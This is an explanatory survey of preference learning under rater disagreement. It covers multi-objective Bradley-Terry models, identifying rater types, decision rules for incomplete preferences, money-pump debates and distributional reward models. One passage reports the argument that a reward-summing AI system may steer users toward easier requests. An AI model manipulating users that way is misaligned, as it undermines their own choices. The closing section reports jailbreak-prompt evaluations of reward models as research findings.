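*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* introduces the multi-objective Bradley-Terry model, which distinguishes indifference from incomparability. The rater sees two options and gives one of four labels: the first is better ($\succ$), the second is better ($\prec$), they are equally good ($\approx$), or they are incomparable ($\parallel$).

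Let $\delta_i$ be the first option's lead on component $i$, and let $\bar\delta$ be the average lead. Each label has a score:

$$h_\succ = \tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_\prec = -\tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_\approx = a, \qquad h_\parallel = \gamma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2} + b.$$

The probability of a label is its $e^h$ divided by the sum of $e^h$ over all four labels. The parameters $a$ and $b$ describe how readily the rater reports indifference and incomparability. The square root measures the spread of the leads, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the rater reacts to that spread. With one component and no incomparability label, the model reduces to a 1970 model by Roger Davidson that allows ties. Removing ties as well gives the Bradley-Terry model.

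Suppose $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $\gamma = 1/2$, and Eva compares B with A. B's leads are −4 and 6, which sum to 2, so the scores for "B is better" and "A is better" are 1 and −1. The leads differ from their average by −5 and 5, so the spread is $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.07, and the incomparability score is about 3.54. The four exponentials are 2.72 for B, 0.37 for A, 2.72 for indifference and 34.31 for incomparability. Eva therefore calls the pair incomparable with probability $34.31/40.12$, or about 86%.

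| Comparison | Lead on force | Lead on fairness | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | −4 | 6 | 6.8% | 0.9% | 6.8% | 85.5% |
| B against C | 2 | 1 | 50.7% | 2.5% | 30.7% | 16.1% |
| B against D | 6 | 2 | 88.9% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| An invented pair | 10 | 0 | 80.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.5% |

In the last row, the first response is far better on force and equal on fairness, so Eva has no conflict, yet the model predicts that she will report a conflict almost a fifth of the time. This happens because the spread measures how much the leads differ in size, even when none is negative. With two components, keeping $\gamma$ below about 0.71 ensures that a clear preference is more likely than incomparability whenever one response dominates. With three components, $\gamma$ must lie between about 0.31 and 0.61 to ensure this and also make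 incomparability the most likely label whenever the components conflict strongly. With four or more, no value of $\gamma$ can do both.

### Why the loss cannot be convex

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the reward gap, meaning that its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points. Any local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* proves that no reasonable model with these four labels and at least two components has a loss that is convex in the leads.

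"Reasonable" means that the most likely label is a clear preference when one option is far better on every component, indifference when all leads are zero, and incomparability when the leads are large and have opposite signs. The proof assumes that the negative logarithm of each label's probability is convex and uses only leads of the form $(x, -x)$.

At both ends of this line, incomparability is the most likely of the four labels, so its probability tends to a value above one quarter. Its negative logarithm therefore has a finite limit at each end. A convex function with finite limits at both ends of a line must be constant, so incomparability has the same probability $p$ everywhere on the line. At zero, indifference must be more likely than incomparability, so $p$ is below one half.

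Far out, indifference must be less likely than $p$. If its probability had a positive limit at one end, convexity would prevent the probability from exceeding that limit anywhere, but the probability at zero is higher. The probability of indifference must therefore fall to zero at both ends. The two clear preferences then share the remaining $1-p$, and since neither can reach $p$, each has a probability above $1-2p$, which is positive. Their negative logarithms therefore have finite limits too, so their probabilities are also constant. With three probabilities constant, the probability of indifference must be constant too, and so zero everywhere. This is a contradiction, because indifference is the most likely label at zero.

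Training can therefore stop at a local minimum. The paper's sample bounds assume that each utility is linear in $k$ known features. Let $R$ bound the parameters and $\Lambda$ the feature differences between compared options. If training finds the global minimum on $N$ comparisons, then with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ the divergence between the true and fitted label distributions is at most

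$$\tilde{O}\!\left(R\Lambda\, d^{3/2} k \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N}}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the bound takes about four times as many labels.

The bound for a local minimum has an extra term proportional to the share of comparisons that the rater labels incomparable. More data does not shrink this term, so the guarantee is weakest for raters who use that label often.

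With two components, we can work around the problem because the spread is proportional to the absolute difference between the two leads, which is linear once we know its sign. An algorithm can solve a convex problem for each possible pattern of signs and keep the best answer. The number of patterns grows polynomially with the number of labels, but the degree of the polynomial rises with the number of features, so the method is impractical for a language model with thousands of features. The researchers leave an efficient method for three components as an open problem.

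### What four labels determine

The bounds apply only to the predicted labels, not to the underlying utilities. The label probabilities depend only on the sum and spread of the leads. The labels can therefore determine the sum of the component utilities, up to a constant, but different sets of component utilities can produce identical labels.

With two components and a known $\gamma$, the only remaining ambiguity is which component comes first. With three, we can replace each utility by twice the average of the three minus that utility. If the first response leads the second by 10, 1 and 1, its leads become −2, 7 and 7. The sum is still 12 and the spread is the same, so every label keeps its probability. But the first response dominates the second under the original utilities and is incomparable to it under the new ones. This is one of infinitely many rotations that leave the label probabilities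 unchanged, so with three or more components the labels don't determine the partial order.

There is another ambiguity even with two components, because doubling $\gamma$ and halving the spread doesn't change the labels. The developer therefore has to fix $\gamma$ in advance. If Eva's true value were 0.1 and the developer chose 0.6, the fit would change B's leads over A from −4 and 6 to about 0.17 and 1.83. Both leads would be positive, so the learned utilities would rank B above A, although Eva finds them incomparable.

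A developer can avoid both ambiguities by ranking one response above another when "the first is better" is the most likely label, because this ranking depends only on quantities that the labels determine. The ranking is transitive if $b = 0$. In that case, X ranks above Y when half the sum of X's leads over Y exceeds both $a$ and $\gamma$ times the spread. If X meets these conditions against Y, and Y against Z, then X meets them against Z, because leads add up and the spread of a total is at most the total of the spreads. The resulting order is not quite dominance, since with Eva's parameters a lead of 10 on one standard outweighs a loss of 1 on the other.

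Recovering this much also requires varied comparisons. The identification theorem needs at least $k(k+1)/2$ distinct feature differences, or about 8.4 million for 4,096 features.

### The GridWorld illustration

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* illustrates these results with an agent that takes 20 steps on a five-by-five grid. One objective rewards reaching the bottom-right cell, and another rewards staying near the top row. In some runs, a third penalizes cells next to two obstacles. A simulated expert compared 5,000 pairs of paths, and the researchers averaged the fitted rewards over ten runs.

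With two objectives, the fit recovered the reward for the bottom-right cell almost exactly and the row pattern of the other reward up to a constant. With three objectives, part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two rewards, and the top-row reward gained a bonus at the bottom-right cell. Mixing of this kind is expected from the rotations.

The test favored the model because the expert's labels came from the model itself, and the researchers fixed $\gamma$ at its true value and knew the number of objectives. With real raters, a developer would have to estimate that number, for instance by checking predictions on held-out labels. Finding the smallest sufficient number for a given order is computationally hard. The experiment involved no human raters and no language model, so we don't know whether people would use the four labels consistently on text, or whether the method works when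 training also changes the features.

### Telling stable disagreement from noise

When components represent raters, a developer may want one per type of rater instead of one per person. Those types are hard to find from anonymous comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that such comparisons aren't enough to determine even the raters' average reward.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) examines what can be learned from labels on a single pair. A 50% win rate could mean that every rater chooses at random, that two equal camps always disagree, or that everyone would decline to choose if the form allowed it. In the paper's model, a rater's lean is the chance of preferring the first response minus the chance of preferring the second. The variance of this lean across raters measures stable disagreement. A win rate of 70% fixes the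 average lean at 0.4, but the variance can be anywhere from 0 to 0.84, and up to 60% of the answers could be hidden refusals to choose.

We can estimate the variance by asking the same rater about the same pair twice. The variance is twice the difference between how often two raters disagree and how often one rater contradicts themselves. At a win rate of 70%, two random raters disagree 42% of the time. If raters contradict themselves 10% of the time, the variance is 0.64, so most of the disagreement comes from stable differences between raters. This calculation assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given the rater's type, so raters who remember their first answer will look more settled than they are.

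Giving raters an option to abstain reveals the hidden refusals, which repeated answers don't. Saravanan and colleagues prove that both kinds of data are necessary to determine all three quantities. In their simulations, 512 ordinary labels per pair and fewer labels of each extra kind were enough to decide whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalize the response or ask for more information. Real preference datasets have far fewer labels per pair, so a developer would have to pool information across pairs.

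### Finding the types of raters

Repeated answers to one question give a variance, not the full distribution of types. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) ask when labels on many different pairs reveal that distribution. They assume a linear reward, $\theta \cdot \phi(y)$, whose weights $\theta$ vary between raters.

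One binary comparison per rater is not enough, however many raters there are. Suppose half the raters have weights $\theta$ and the other half $-\theta$. Since $\sigma(t) + \sigma(-t) = 1$, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. The problem comes from the shape of the sigmoid:

$$\sigma(t) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{t}{4} - \tfrac{t^3}{48} + \cdots$$

After the constant term, the expansion has only odd powers of $t$. Win rates therefore depend on the averages of $t$, $t^3$ and so on across raters, but not on the average of $t^2$, which would show how far apart the raters are.

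Asking raters to choose among three responses supplies the missing information. Suppose one camp gives three responses rewards of 3, 0 and −3, and an equally large camp gives them −3, 0 and 3. All pairwise win rates are 50%. But when raters pick the best of the three, the second response wins about 5% of the time and the others about 48% each. If everyone were indifferent, each response would win a third of the time.

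Chidambaram and colleagues restate a 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and coauthors that makes this general. One choice among at least three responses per rater identifies the full distribution of $\theta$, given infinitely many raters and three further conditions:

- The averages of powers of $\theta$ are finite and don't grow too fast, as with a normal distribution.
- The features of the responses vary continuously in every direction around zero.
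- The prompts and responses that raters see are unrelated to their types.

The last condition fails if raters write their own prompts. The condition on features is also hard to meet for text, because a language model's samples may cover only a small part of the feature space.

Two binary comparisons per rater are enough under analogous conditions, if the dataset shows which comparisons came from the same rater and the rater's errors on the two are independent. The probability that a rater picks the first response both times is the average of $\sigma(t_1)\sigma(t_2)$, whose series expansion contains the term $t_1t_2/16$. We can recover the second moments of $\theta$ from this term, and the other even moments from products of $t_1$ with higher odd powers of $t_2$. With the two opposed camps, if the reward gap is 3 in both comparisons, a rater's two choices match the same camp about 91% of the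 time, compared with 50% if everyone were indifferent.

These results assume that features explain preferences. In *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings over Discrete Choices*, Sher, Fox and colleagues drop this assumption and find that choices from varying sets of options give only bounds on how common each ranking is. For example, suppose one population is split evenly between raters who rank four responses 1, 2, 3, 4 and raters who rank them 2, 1, 4, 3, while another is split evenly between 1, 2, 4, 3 and 2, 1, 3, 4. The two populations choose each response at the same rate from every possible set. Linking each rater's comparisons distinguishes them, because raters who prefer 1 to 2 also prefer 3 to 4 in the first population but 4 to 3 in the second.

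A developer can instead estimate one rater's weights directly. This requires at least as many sufficiently different comparisons as there are features, each repeated enough times to estimate the probability of each choice. Methods that assume raters share some structure need fewer labels.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the value of a third option with simulated users, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user made one choice between phrases. They trained a separate language model for each inferred type, alternating between estimating users' types and updating the models. The table shows how often the best model for each personality predicted that personality's preferences.

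| Training data | First opposed type | Second opposed type | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Choices among three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True types known, with more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Adding a third option helped with the opposed types, as the theory predicts, but the results were still much worse than when training with known types. Some of the gain may also come from the extra information in any choice among three options. Identification means only that unlimited data would reveal the types, and the experiment suggests that learning them from a single choice per user takes many users.

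## Choosing and training a policy with a partial order

A developer who has learned Ann's, Ben's and Cal's utilities still has to decide what a language model should do when a user asks about banning cars. The unanimity order excludes neither A nor B, but the model has to produce a response. Standard decision theory treats incomplete preferences as irrational, and Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that it therefore gives no guidance to people who have them. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for such cases.

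### Rules for choosing

The most permissive rule allows any undominated option. It allows A and B but excludes C and D, because all three raters prefer B to C and to D. It also allows every policy that mixes A and B, but no policy that gives C or D any probability, since every rater would gain if that probability moved to B.

The rule ignores the size of gains and losses, so one rater's tiny preference can keep a response undominated. Gorno and Rivello (2020), in *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences*, describe a shopper with one dollar to spend on apples and pears. One scale counts all fruit equally, and another counts each pear double. She prefers one basket to another only if it scores at least as high on both scales and higher on at least one. If an apple costs a dollar and a pear costs even slightly more, buying one apple is undominated, because everything else she can afford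 scores lower on the equal scale. If a pear also costs a dollar, it ties with the apple on that scale and beats it on the other, so the apple is dominated. Small errors in fitted utilities can likewise move a response into or out of the undominated set.

Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, allows an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one probability distribution in a set. *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, uses a set of pairs instead, each with a probability distribution and a utility function, so the rule also covers raters with different values. If the set includes every weighted average of the raters' utilities, an allowed option must maximize the expected value of at least one of those averages.

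Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast Levi's rule with the undominated rule in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. The earlier example with responses J, K and L shows the difference. L is undominated among the single responses, but no weighting makes it best, because J or K always has a weighted average of at least 5 and L has only 4. If the policy can randomize, both rules exclude L, since the coin toss between J and K dominates it. The difference therefore matters mainly for systems that pick one response from a list of candidates without randomizing. In the car example, both rules allow A, B and every mixture of the two.

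Levi's rule also requires deciding which weightings to include. If L were worth 6 to each rater, an even weighting would make L best, but neither rater's own utilities would. Adding averages of the two raters' utilities doesn't change the unanimity order, so the order doesn't determine whether Levi's rule allows L.

Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* combines incomplete preferences with an inertia rule, under which a person leaves the status quo only for something they prefer to it. For a group of raters, this means leaving the status quo only if at least one rater gains and none loses. The table applies the rule to the car example. The last column gives the largest share of A in a mixture of A and B that leaves no rater worse off.

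| Status quo | Single responses the rule accepts | Largest share of A |
|---|---|---|
| Always D | B, C | 33% |
| Always C | B | 17% |
| All four equally often | B | 38% |
| Always B | None | 0% |
| Always A | None | 100% |

The model can move from D to C or B but not to A, because Ben prefers D to A. It can't move from A, because A is Ann's and Cal's favorite. The rule never makes a rater worse off, but where the model ends up depends on where it starts. The model also needs another rule to choose among the improvements, because if it starts from D, it could move to C and stop there.

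A model can also decline, ask the user a question or offer several answers. Raters can compare each of these with other responses. In the example, declining is response D, which all three raters rank below B and C. Asking whether the user wants an argument or an overview works well when the disagreement comes from taste or an unclear request, as much of it did in the preference datasets. It works less well when raters disagree about what a model should tell anyone, for instance because one thinks an answer is dangerous. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, recommend representations with several utilities partly because a system with them can show people which choices are hard.

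### Training for an improvement that no rater rejects

A training algorithm needs a direction in which to move probability. If the starting model is the status quo, the algorithm can look for a policy that every rater finds at least as good. *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) does this using only rankings. It requires the new policy to dominate the starting policy, in Drago and colleagues' sense, on every rater's ranking, whatever utilities fit that ranking. Moving to the new policy therefore can't lower any measure of social welfare that never falls when individuals gain.

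Farajzadeh and colleagues show that moving probability from one output to another preserves this guarantee if every rater ranks the second output at least as high. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several outputs from the starting policy and collect each rater's ranking of them.
2. Go through the raters in random order. For each one, move probability to that rater's favorite output from the outputs that all raters rank below it.
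3. Train the policy toward the resulting probabilities with a version of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Suppose the sample contains A, B, C and D, each with a probability of 25% under the starting policy. Ann's favorite is A, but no response is ranked below A by everyone, so no probability moves on her turn. None moves on Cal's turn either. On Ben's turn, his favorite, B, takes the probability of C and D. The target therefore keeps A at 25% and raises B to 75%. Ann's expected utility rises from 5 to 7, Ben's from 3.75 to 4.5, and Cal's from 5.25 to 7.75.

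The order of the raters matters when a bad output's probability could move to either of two better outputs that the raters disagree about. Suppose everyone ranks X and Y above Z, two raters prefer X to Y, and one prefers Y to X. Whoever comes first moves all of Z's probability to their favorite, so X receives it two times out of three. The method thus divides the probability between X and Y in proportion to the number of raters who prefer each.

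The method can also miss improvements. Suppose one rater ranks four outputs P, R, Q, S from best to worst, and another ranks them Q, R, P, S. Under any utilities consistent with these rankings, a policy that gives P and Q half the time each is at least as good for both raters as one that gives R and S half the time each. But the raters disagree about whether P is better than R and whether Q is better than R, so if the method starts from the second policy, it can move probability away from S but not from R.

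Farajzadeh and colleagues tested the method in Point Bot, a simulation in which a robot steers across a flat space to a goal. Two simulated rankers both preferred short paths. One also preferred paths that avoided certain gray regions, and the other was indifferent to those regions. The starting policy imitated demonstrations that reflected both preferences. One comparison method trained a policy on a weighted combination of the rankers' true rewards, with a bonus for varied paths. Another, self-play preference optimization, used pairwise preferences without a reward function.

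The table gives each change in reward as a multiple of the standard deviation of the starting policy's reward. The column for both rankers uses an equal mixture of their rewards and that mixture's standard deviation. The pairing columns show how many of 100 new paths the researchers could match one-to-one with 100 old paths so that the ranker preferred the new path in each pair.

| Method | First ranker | Second ranker | Both | Pairing, first | Pairing, second |
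|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined true rewards | +0.84 | −0.40 | +0.55 | 79.0% | 36.4% |
| Self-play | +1.80 | −0.22 | +1.77 | 100.0% | 41.0% |
| Stochastic dominance | +0.62 | +0.44 | +1.09 | 100.0% | 98.8% |

Only the stochastic dominance method improved results for both rankers. It also kept a range of paths, some through the gray regions and some around them, while the combined-reward method converged on a single kind of path. But protecting the second ranker meant a smaller gain on the equal mixture than self-play achieved. The combined-reward method came last on that mixture even though it had the true rewards, so its weights, its bonus for variety or its training may have been poorly suited to the task.

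The guarantee applies to the target probabilities, which a trained network only approximates. This may explain why the last figure is not 100%. The experiment also had only two rankers, who shared a strong interest in short paths. With many human raters, outputs that everyone ranks lower become rare, as the loss of pairs from the unanimity order showed, so the method has less probability to move.

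### Several policies, and goals beyond a weighted sum

A developer who doesn't want to settle on one compromise can train several policies, each with different weights on the raters, to approximate the Pareto front. The drift penalty helps spread these policies out. If Ann and Cal each get a weight of 1 and Ben gets a weight of $b$, and the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, then A's weighted reward minus B's is $(7-6b)/(2+b)$. Without the penalty, the best policy jumps from always A to always B as $b$ passes 7/6. With a penalty of $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that gives A and B equally often, the change is gradual, and A is 1.4 times as likely as B at $b = 1$ and 0.29 times as likely at $b = 2$. The penalty also leaves some probability on C and D, so these policies only come close to the front.

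In principle, a developer can even postpone the choice of weights until deployment. Let $\pi_i$ be the best policy for rater $i$ alone under the same drift penalty. The formula for the optimal policy then implies that the best policy for weights $w_i$ that add up to 1 is

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i}.$$

The developer could train one policy per rater and combine them afterward by multiplying their probabilities, using any weights. But a language model builds a response word by word, and nobody can compute this product for all possible responses, so the developer has to approximate it.

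Some goals can't be expressed as a weighted sum of rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study tasks with several reward functions and ask when a single Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, can replace them. The goals they consider include maximizing the lowest of the expected rewards, maximizing the rewards in strict order of priority, meeting as many thresholds as possible, and maximizing one reward while keeping another above a floor. They prove that if a single Markovian reward ranks all policies as a goal does, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. No weighted sum does this for any of these four goals, so no single Markovian reward does either, except in degenerate cases such as a floor that every policy already meets.

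The car example shows why a single reward can't always represent a threshold goal. Suppose the goal is to give as many raters as possible an expected utility of at least 5. Always giving B satisfies all three raters, and so does giving B five times out of six and A otherwise, since Ben's expected utility is then exactly 5. A single reward would have to score these two policies equally, which is possible only if A and B have the same reward. Always giving A would then score the same as always giving B, even though it satisfies only Ann and Cal.

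In tasks with many steps, the best action may also depend on what has already happened. To raise the lowest of its reward totals, a system should pursue whichever reward it has collected less of so far, but a Markovian reward does not track those totals.

Skalse and Abate compare their theorem with Harsanyi's, but theirs covers only the policies available in a given environment. It also applies only to goals that rank every pair of policies, which excludes the unanimity order.

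The theorem doesn't prevent a developer from training for such goals. It concerns rewards that reproduce the whole ranking of policies, but a reward can identify a desired policy without doing that. An algorithm can also adjust the weights as it runs. Suppose the status quo, D, sets a floor of 4 for Ben's expected utility, and the goal is to maximize Ann's and Cal's total utility while respecting that floor. The algorithm raises Ben's weight when his expected utility is below 4 and lowers it when his expected utility is above 4. The solution chooses A a third of the time and B otherwise, and the floor determines Ben's weight, which is 7/6.

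### The money-pump objection

A rule that works for a single choice can cause losses over a series of choices, such as when a system revises a document in stages or a developer releases one model after another. Decision theorists study such losses with money pumps, sequences of trades that leave people with something worse than they could have kept for free. Suppose each typing error in a response lowers every rater's score by half a point, and a system that follows the undominated rule starts with an error-free copy of A.

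1. The system can replace flawless A with B. The raters disagree about these two, so the rule permits the trade.
2. The system can then replace B with a copy of A that contains one error. The raters disagree again, so the rule permits this trade too.

The system ends up with a flawed copy of A, although all three raters prefer the flawless copy it started with. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, acknowledges that this sequence doesn't prove much by itself, because the system could have stopped at B without violating any preference. He therefore constructs a sequence meant to force the loss. In the car version of this sequence, the system again starts with flawless A and receives up to four offers.

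| Offer | If the system accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A with one error | It receives offer 2 |
| 2 | A with two errors | It receives offer 3 |
| 3 | Flawless B | It receives offer 4 |
| 4 | B with one error | It keeps flawless A |

The system knows all the offers in advance and reasons backward. At offer 4, the raters disagree, so the system might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 3 could therefore lead to a flawed copy of B and can't lead to anything the raters all prefer to flawless B, so a cautious system accepts offer 3. Offer 2 is then a choice between A with two errors and flawless B, and the system might again accept or refuse. Refusing offer 1 could therefore lead to A with two errors and can't lead to anything the raters all prefer to A with one error, so the system accepts offer 1. It ends up with A with one error, although it could have kept flawless A by refusing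 every offer.

This trap affects only systems that look ahead. A system that judged each offer separately would refuse the first, because every rater prefers flawless A.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that a system can avoid the loss with a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it turned down earlier. In the two-step sequence, a system that has given up flawless A for B would refuse the flawed copy of A. In Gustafsson's sequence, a system that had refused flawless B at offer 3 would not accept the flawed copy at offer 4. It can then safely refuse offer 1, because it will end up with flawless A or flawless B.

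Thornley argues that this policy never requires acting against a preference, provided that strict preferences are transitive and the system can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the policy excludes option B because it is worse than option A, which the system rejected earlier. Some option C that is not worse than A must remain, or the system would not have rejected A. C can't be worse than B, because transitivity would then make C worse than A too.

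The dispute is about whether rejected options may influence later choices. Gustafsson assumes that they may not, so once flawless A is gone, he considers only the options still available. This principle is plausible for a person deciding what to do next. It is less compelling for a developer, who can program a system to keep track of the options it has rejected and has a good reason to do so, since all the raters would otherwise complain about the result.

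*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns Thornley's reply into a formal rule. At each point, the system finds the acceptable plans among those still available, then picks any of them that was not dominated at an earlier point by another plan in that set. Petersen proves that a system planning with this rule never accepts a sure loss or gives up a sure gain, and extends the result to uncertain outcomes.

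Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible theory of incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it accepts the principle that we shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than its rival. The unanimity order is transitive but violates this principle. Suppose one policy gives flawless A if a coin lands heads and flawless B if it lands tails. Another gives B with one error on heads and A with one error on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the raters disagree about which policy produced the better response, so the second policy never does worse. But every rater's expected utility is half a point higher under the first, so the order ranks the second policy lower. This seems a reason to reject the principle, since the second policy is the first with the coin's sides swapped and an error added to each response.

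### Contracts that fill the gaps

A system that follows Bewley's rule accepts only unanimous improvements, so it can't lose in a money pump, but it can miss gains. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that this gives groups a reason to complete their preferences. In their example, two people share a pizza and receive random offers to exchange it. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. One vetoes trades from mushroom to anchovy, and the other vetoes trades from anchovy to pepperoni, so they never trade mushroom for pepperoni by way of anchovy. Both can gain if each gives up one veto.

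The car example has the same structure, with C in place of mushroom, A in place of anchovy and B in place of pepperoni. Suppose that half the time the model has C and can switch to A, and the other half it has A and can switch to B. Ben vetoes the first switch, and Ann and Cal veto the second. With all vetoes in force, the model gives C and A equally often. If the raters agree to drop these vetoes, it gives A and B equally often. Ann's expected utility rises from 7 to 8, Ben's from 2.5 to 3, and Cal's from 6.5 to 8.5.

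If one opportunity comes up more often than the other, the contract can balance the two by randomizing. Suppose the model has A three times as often as it has C. The raters can agree to accept the switch from C to A every time and the switch from A to B only a third of the time. A then appears as often as before, and B replaces C. Wentworth and Lorell claim that such an improvement exists whenever a group ranks one option above another and leaves a third option unranked against both. On this view, only preferences that maximize a utility function are stable.

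Thornley replied in the discussion under their post that the argument depends on vetoing each trade separately. A system could instead compare whole sequences of trades and exclude any that another available sequence dominates. If it foresees the move from A to B, it can trade C for A and get the gain without ranking A against B or C. If it doesn't foresee the move, it won't notice the missed gain, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

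Wentworth replied that real systems fall between these cases, because they can expect future trades without knowing which ones will come. Thornley extended the rule to cover such systems. If the later trade has an even chance of happening, the system can treat accepting A as a lottery over its possible results and compare that lottery with keeping C. He also accepted that a designer who plans ahead might want to complete the preferences of a system that doesn't plan ahead.

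That exception matters for reward models because a training algorithm that adjusts one network across millions of prompts could make similar trades between raters, even though the raters don't meet to write contracts. Wentworth and Lorell mention that a designer or gradient descent could do this. However, their argument needs some agreement about facts. They acknowledge that people who disagree about which offers will come may find no set of probabilities that suits them all.

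Another concern is that the rules of Thornley and Petersen will fill the gaps anyway as a system accumulates past choices. Petersen argues that when the system knows all its options in advance, it is carrying out a plan that it was free to choose or not. When unexpected options appear, he proves a limit on how far the gaps can close. If the options can be sorted into classes so that the order ranks every pair within a class and no pair across classes, the choice stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes. For the four single responses, the classes are A alone and B, C and D together, so the choice between A and B stays arbitrary.

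The limit doesn't apply to policies, because they can't always be sorted this way. The earlier mixture of A and B ranks above C, and so does B, but the mixture and B are unranked relative to each other. A comment under Petersen's post objects more broadly that a system which picks one plan arbitrarily and sticks to it behaves from then on as if its preferences were complete.

### Is expected utility the right standard?

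Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems need not maximize expected utility. They rely partly on Thornley's and Petersen's replies, and cite Modibo Camara's result that, for a large class of utility functions, no tractable procedure makes choices that satisfy the axioms of expected utility. They also note that we can describe almost any behavior, even doing nothing, as maximizing some utility function. We can therefore predict little about what a system will do from the fact that it maximizes expected utility.

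Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that leaving some outcomes unranked can make a system more faithful and safer. A system with complete preferences may steer people toward one career or form of society before they have decided which they prefer. It may also steer them toward requests that are easy to satisfy, because a system that adds up rewards over time, each based on the user's current request, gains by persuading the user to ask for something easier. To remove this incentive, they suggest ranking outcomes only when the sequence of requests is the same. They admit that nobody knows how to build this into large systems.

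These arguments better support allowing gaps than requiring them. The tractability problem also affects partial orders, since finding a smallest set of utilities to represent one can be computationally hard. The proposal about requests concerns gaps that a designer adds for safety, which may not match the pairs on which raters disagree.

### Hidden weights

The comment on Petersen's post applies similarly to language models. If a model always answers and its policy is undominated, some set of weights on the raters would have justified that policy. A developer who claims to have left the raters' disagreement open may therefore have chosen weights without admitting it.

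Choosing separately for each prompt does not avoid this. In the earlier example with two prompts, each choice was undominated on its own prompt, but changing the weights between prompts left both Ann and Ben worse off than they could have been. If no single set of weights fits the policy across all prompts, some other policy would be better for someone and worse for no one.

The objection is therefore correct about what the model does, but the weights are less informative than they seem. Without a drift penalty, Ben can't tell from his weight of 7/6 which policy he will get, because that weight fits both a policy that gives A 10% of the time and one that gives it 90% of the time. His expected utility is 5.4 under the first and 0.6 under the second.

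A policy may also fit some set of weights without responding to changes as if it used them. Suppose Ben's weight is 1.2, so that B leads A by 0.2 in the weighted sum. Correcting an error in A adds 1.6 to its total, so a model that maximizes the sum switches from always choosing B to always choosing A. Because all raters prefer the corrected A to the old one, the method of Farajzadeh and colleagues instead moves A's probability to the corrected version and leaves B's probability unchanged.

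In that method, the starting model determines the policy. If it gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, no change benefits everyone, so training leaves those shares unchanged. How often the model argues for a ban then depends entirely on the starting model's earlier training, not on the raters' labels. A developer who openly chose how much weight to give Ben's preferences would at least have to justify that choice to him.

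## Other ways to keep disagreement, and how they perform

The unanimity order doesn't record how many raters hold a view or how strongly they hold it. Other methods keep some of this information. They all rank A and B, but they don't all give the same ranking.

Standard training tends to amplify the majority's view. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked two small language models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. When the data contained conflicting preferences, the chosen response's lead over the rejected one grew for labels that matched the majority's view, but was negative and kept falling for minority labels. This is unavoidable if both groups label the same pair, because raising response A's lead over response B lowers B's lead over A by the same amount.

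### Scores with a spread

In 2023, *Distributional Preference Learning* proposed giving each response a distribution of utilities instead of one score. In the simplest version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response. It predicts that a rater will prefer X to Y with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(X)-\mu(Y)}{\sqrt{s(X)^2+s(Y)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A second version spreads probability over a fixed list of utility values. Both versions need only anonymous comparisons.

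The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model isn't given the standard each rater used, so the two conflict much as two groups of raters would. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in utility in a model trained only on helpfulness and 77% in one trained only on harmlessness, but just 53% in a model trained on both. This drop shows that the method detected the hidden conflict.

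The researchers then compared safe and harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help. A scalar model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. The version with a list of values did worse by itself, at 32.1%, but ranking answers by the bottom 1% of their distributions cut the rate to 13.4%. The improvement therefore came from the cautious ranking, not from modeling the spread alone. The list version's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the scalar model.

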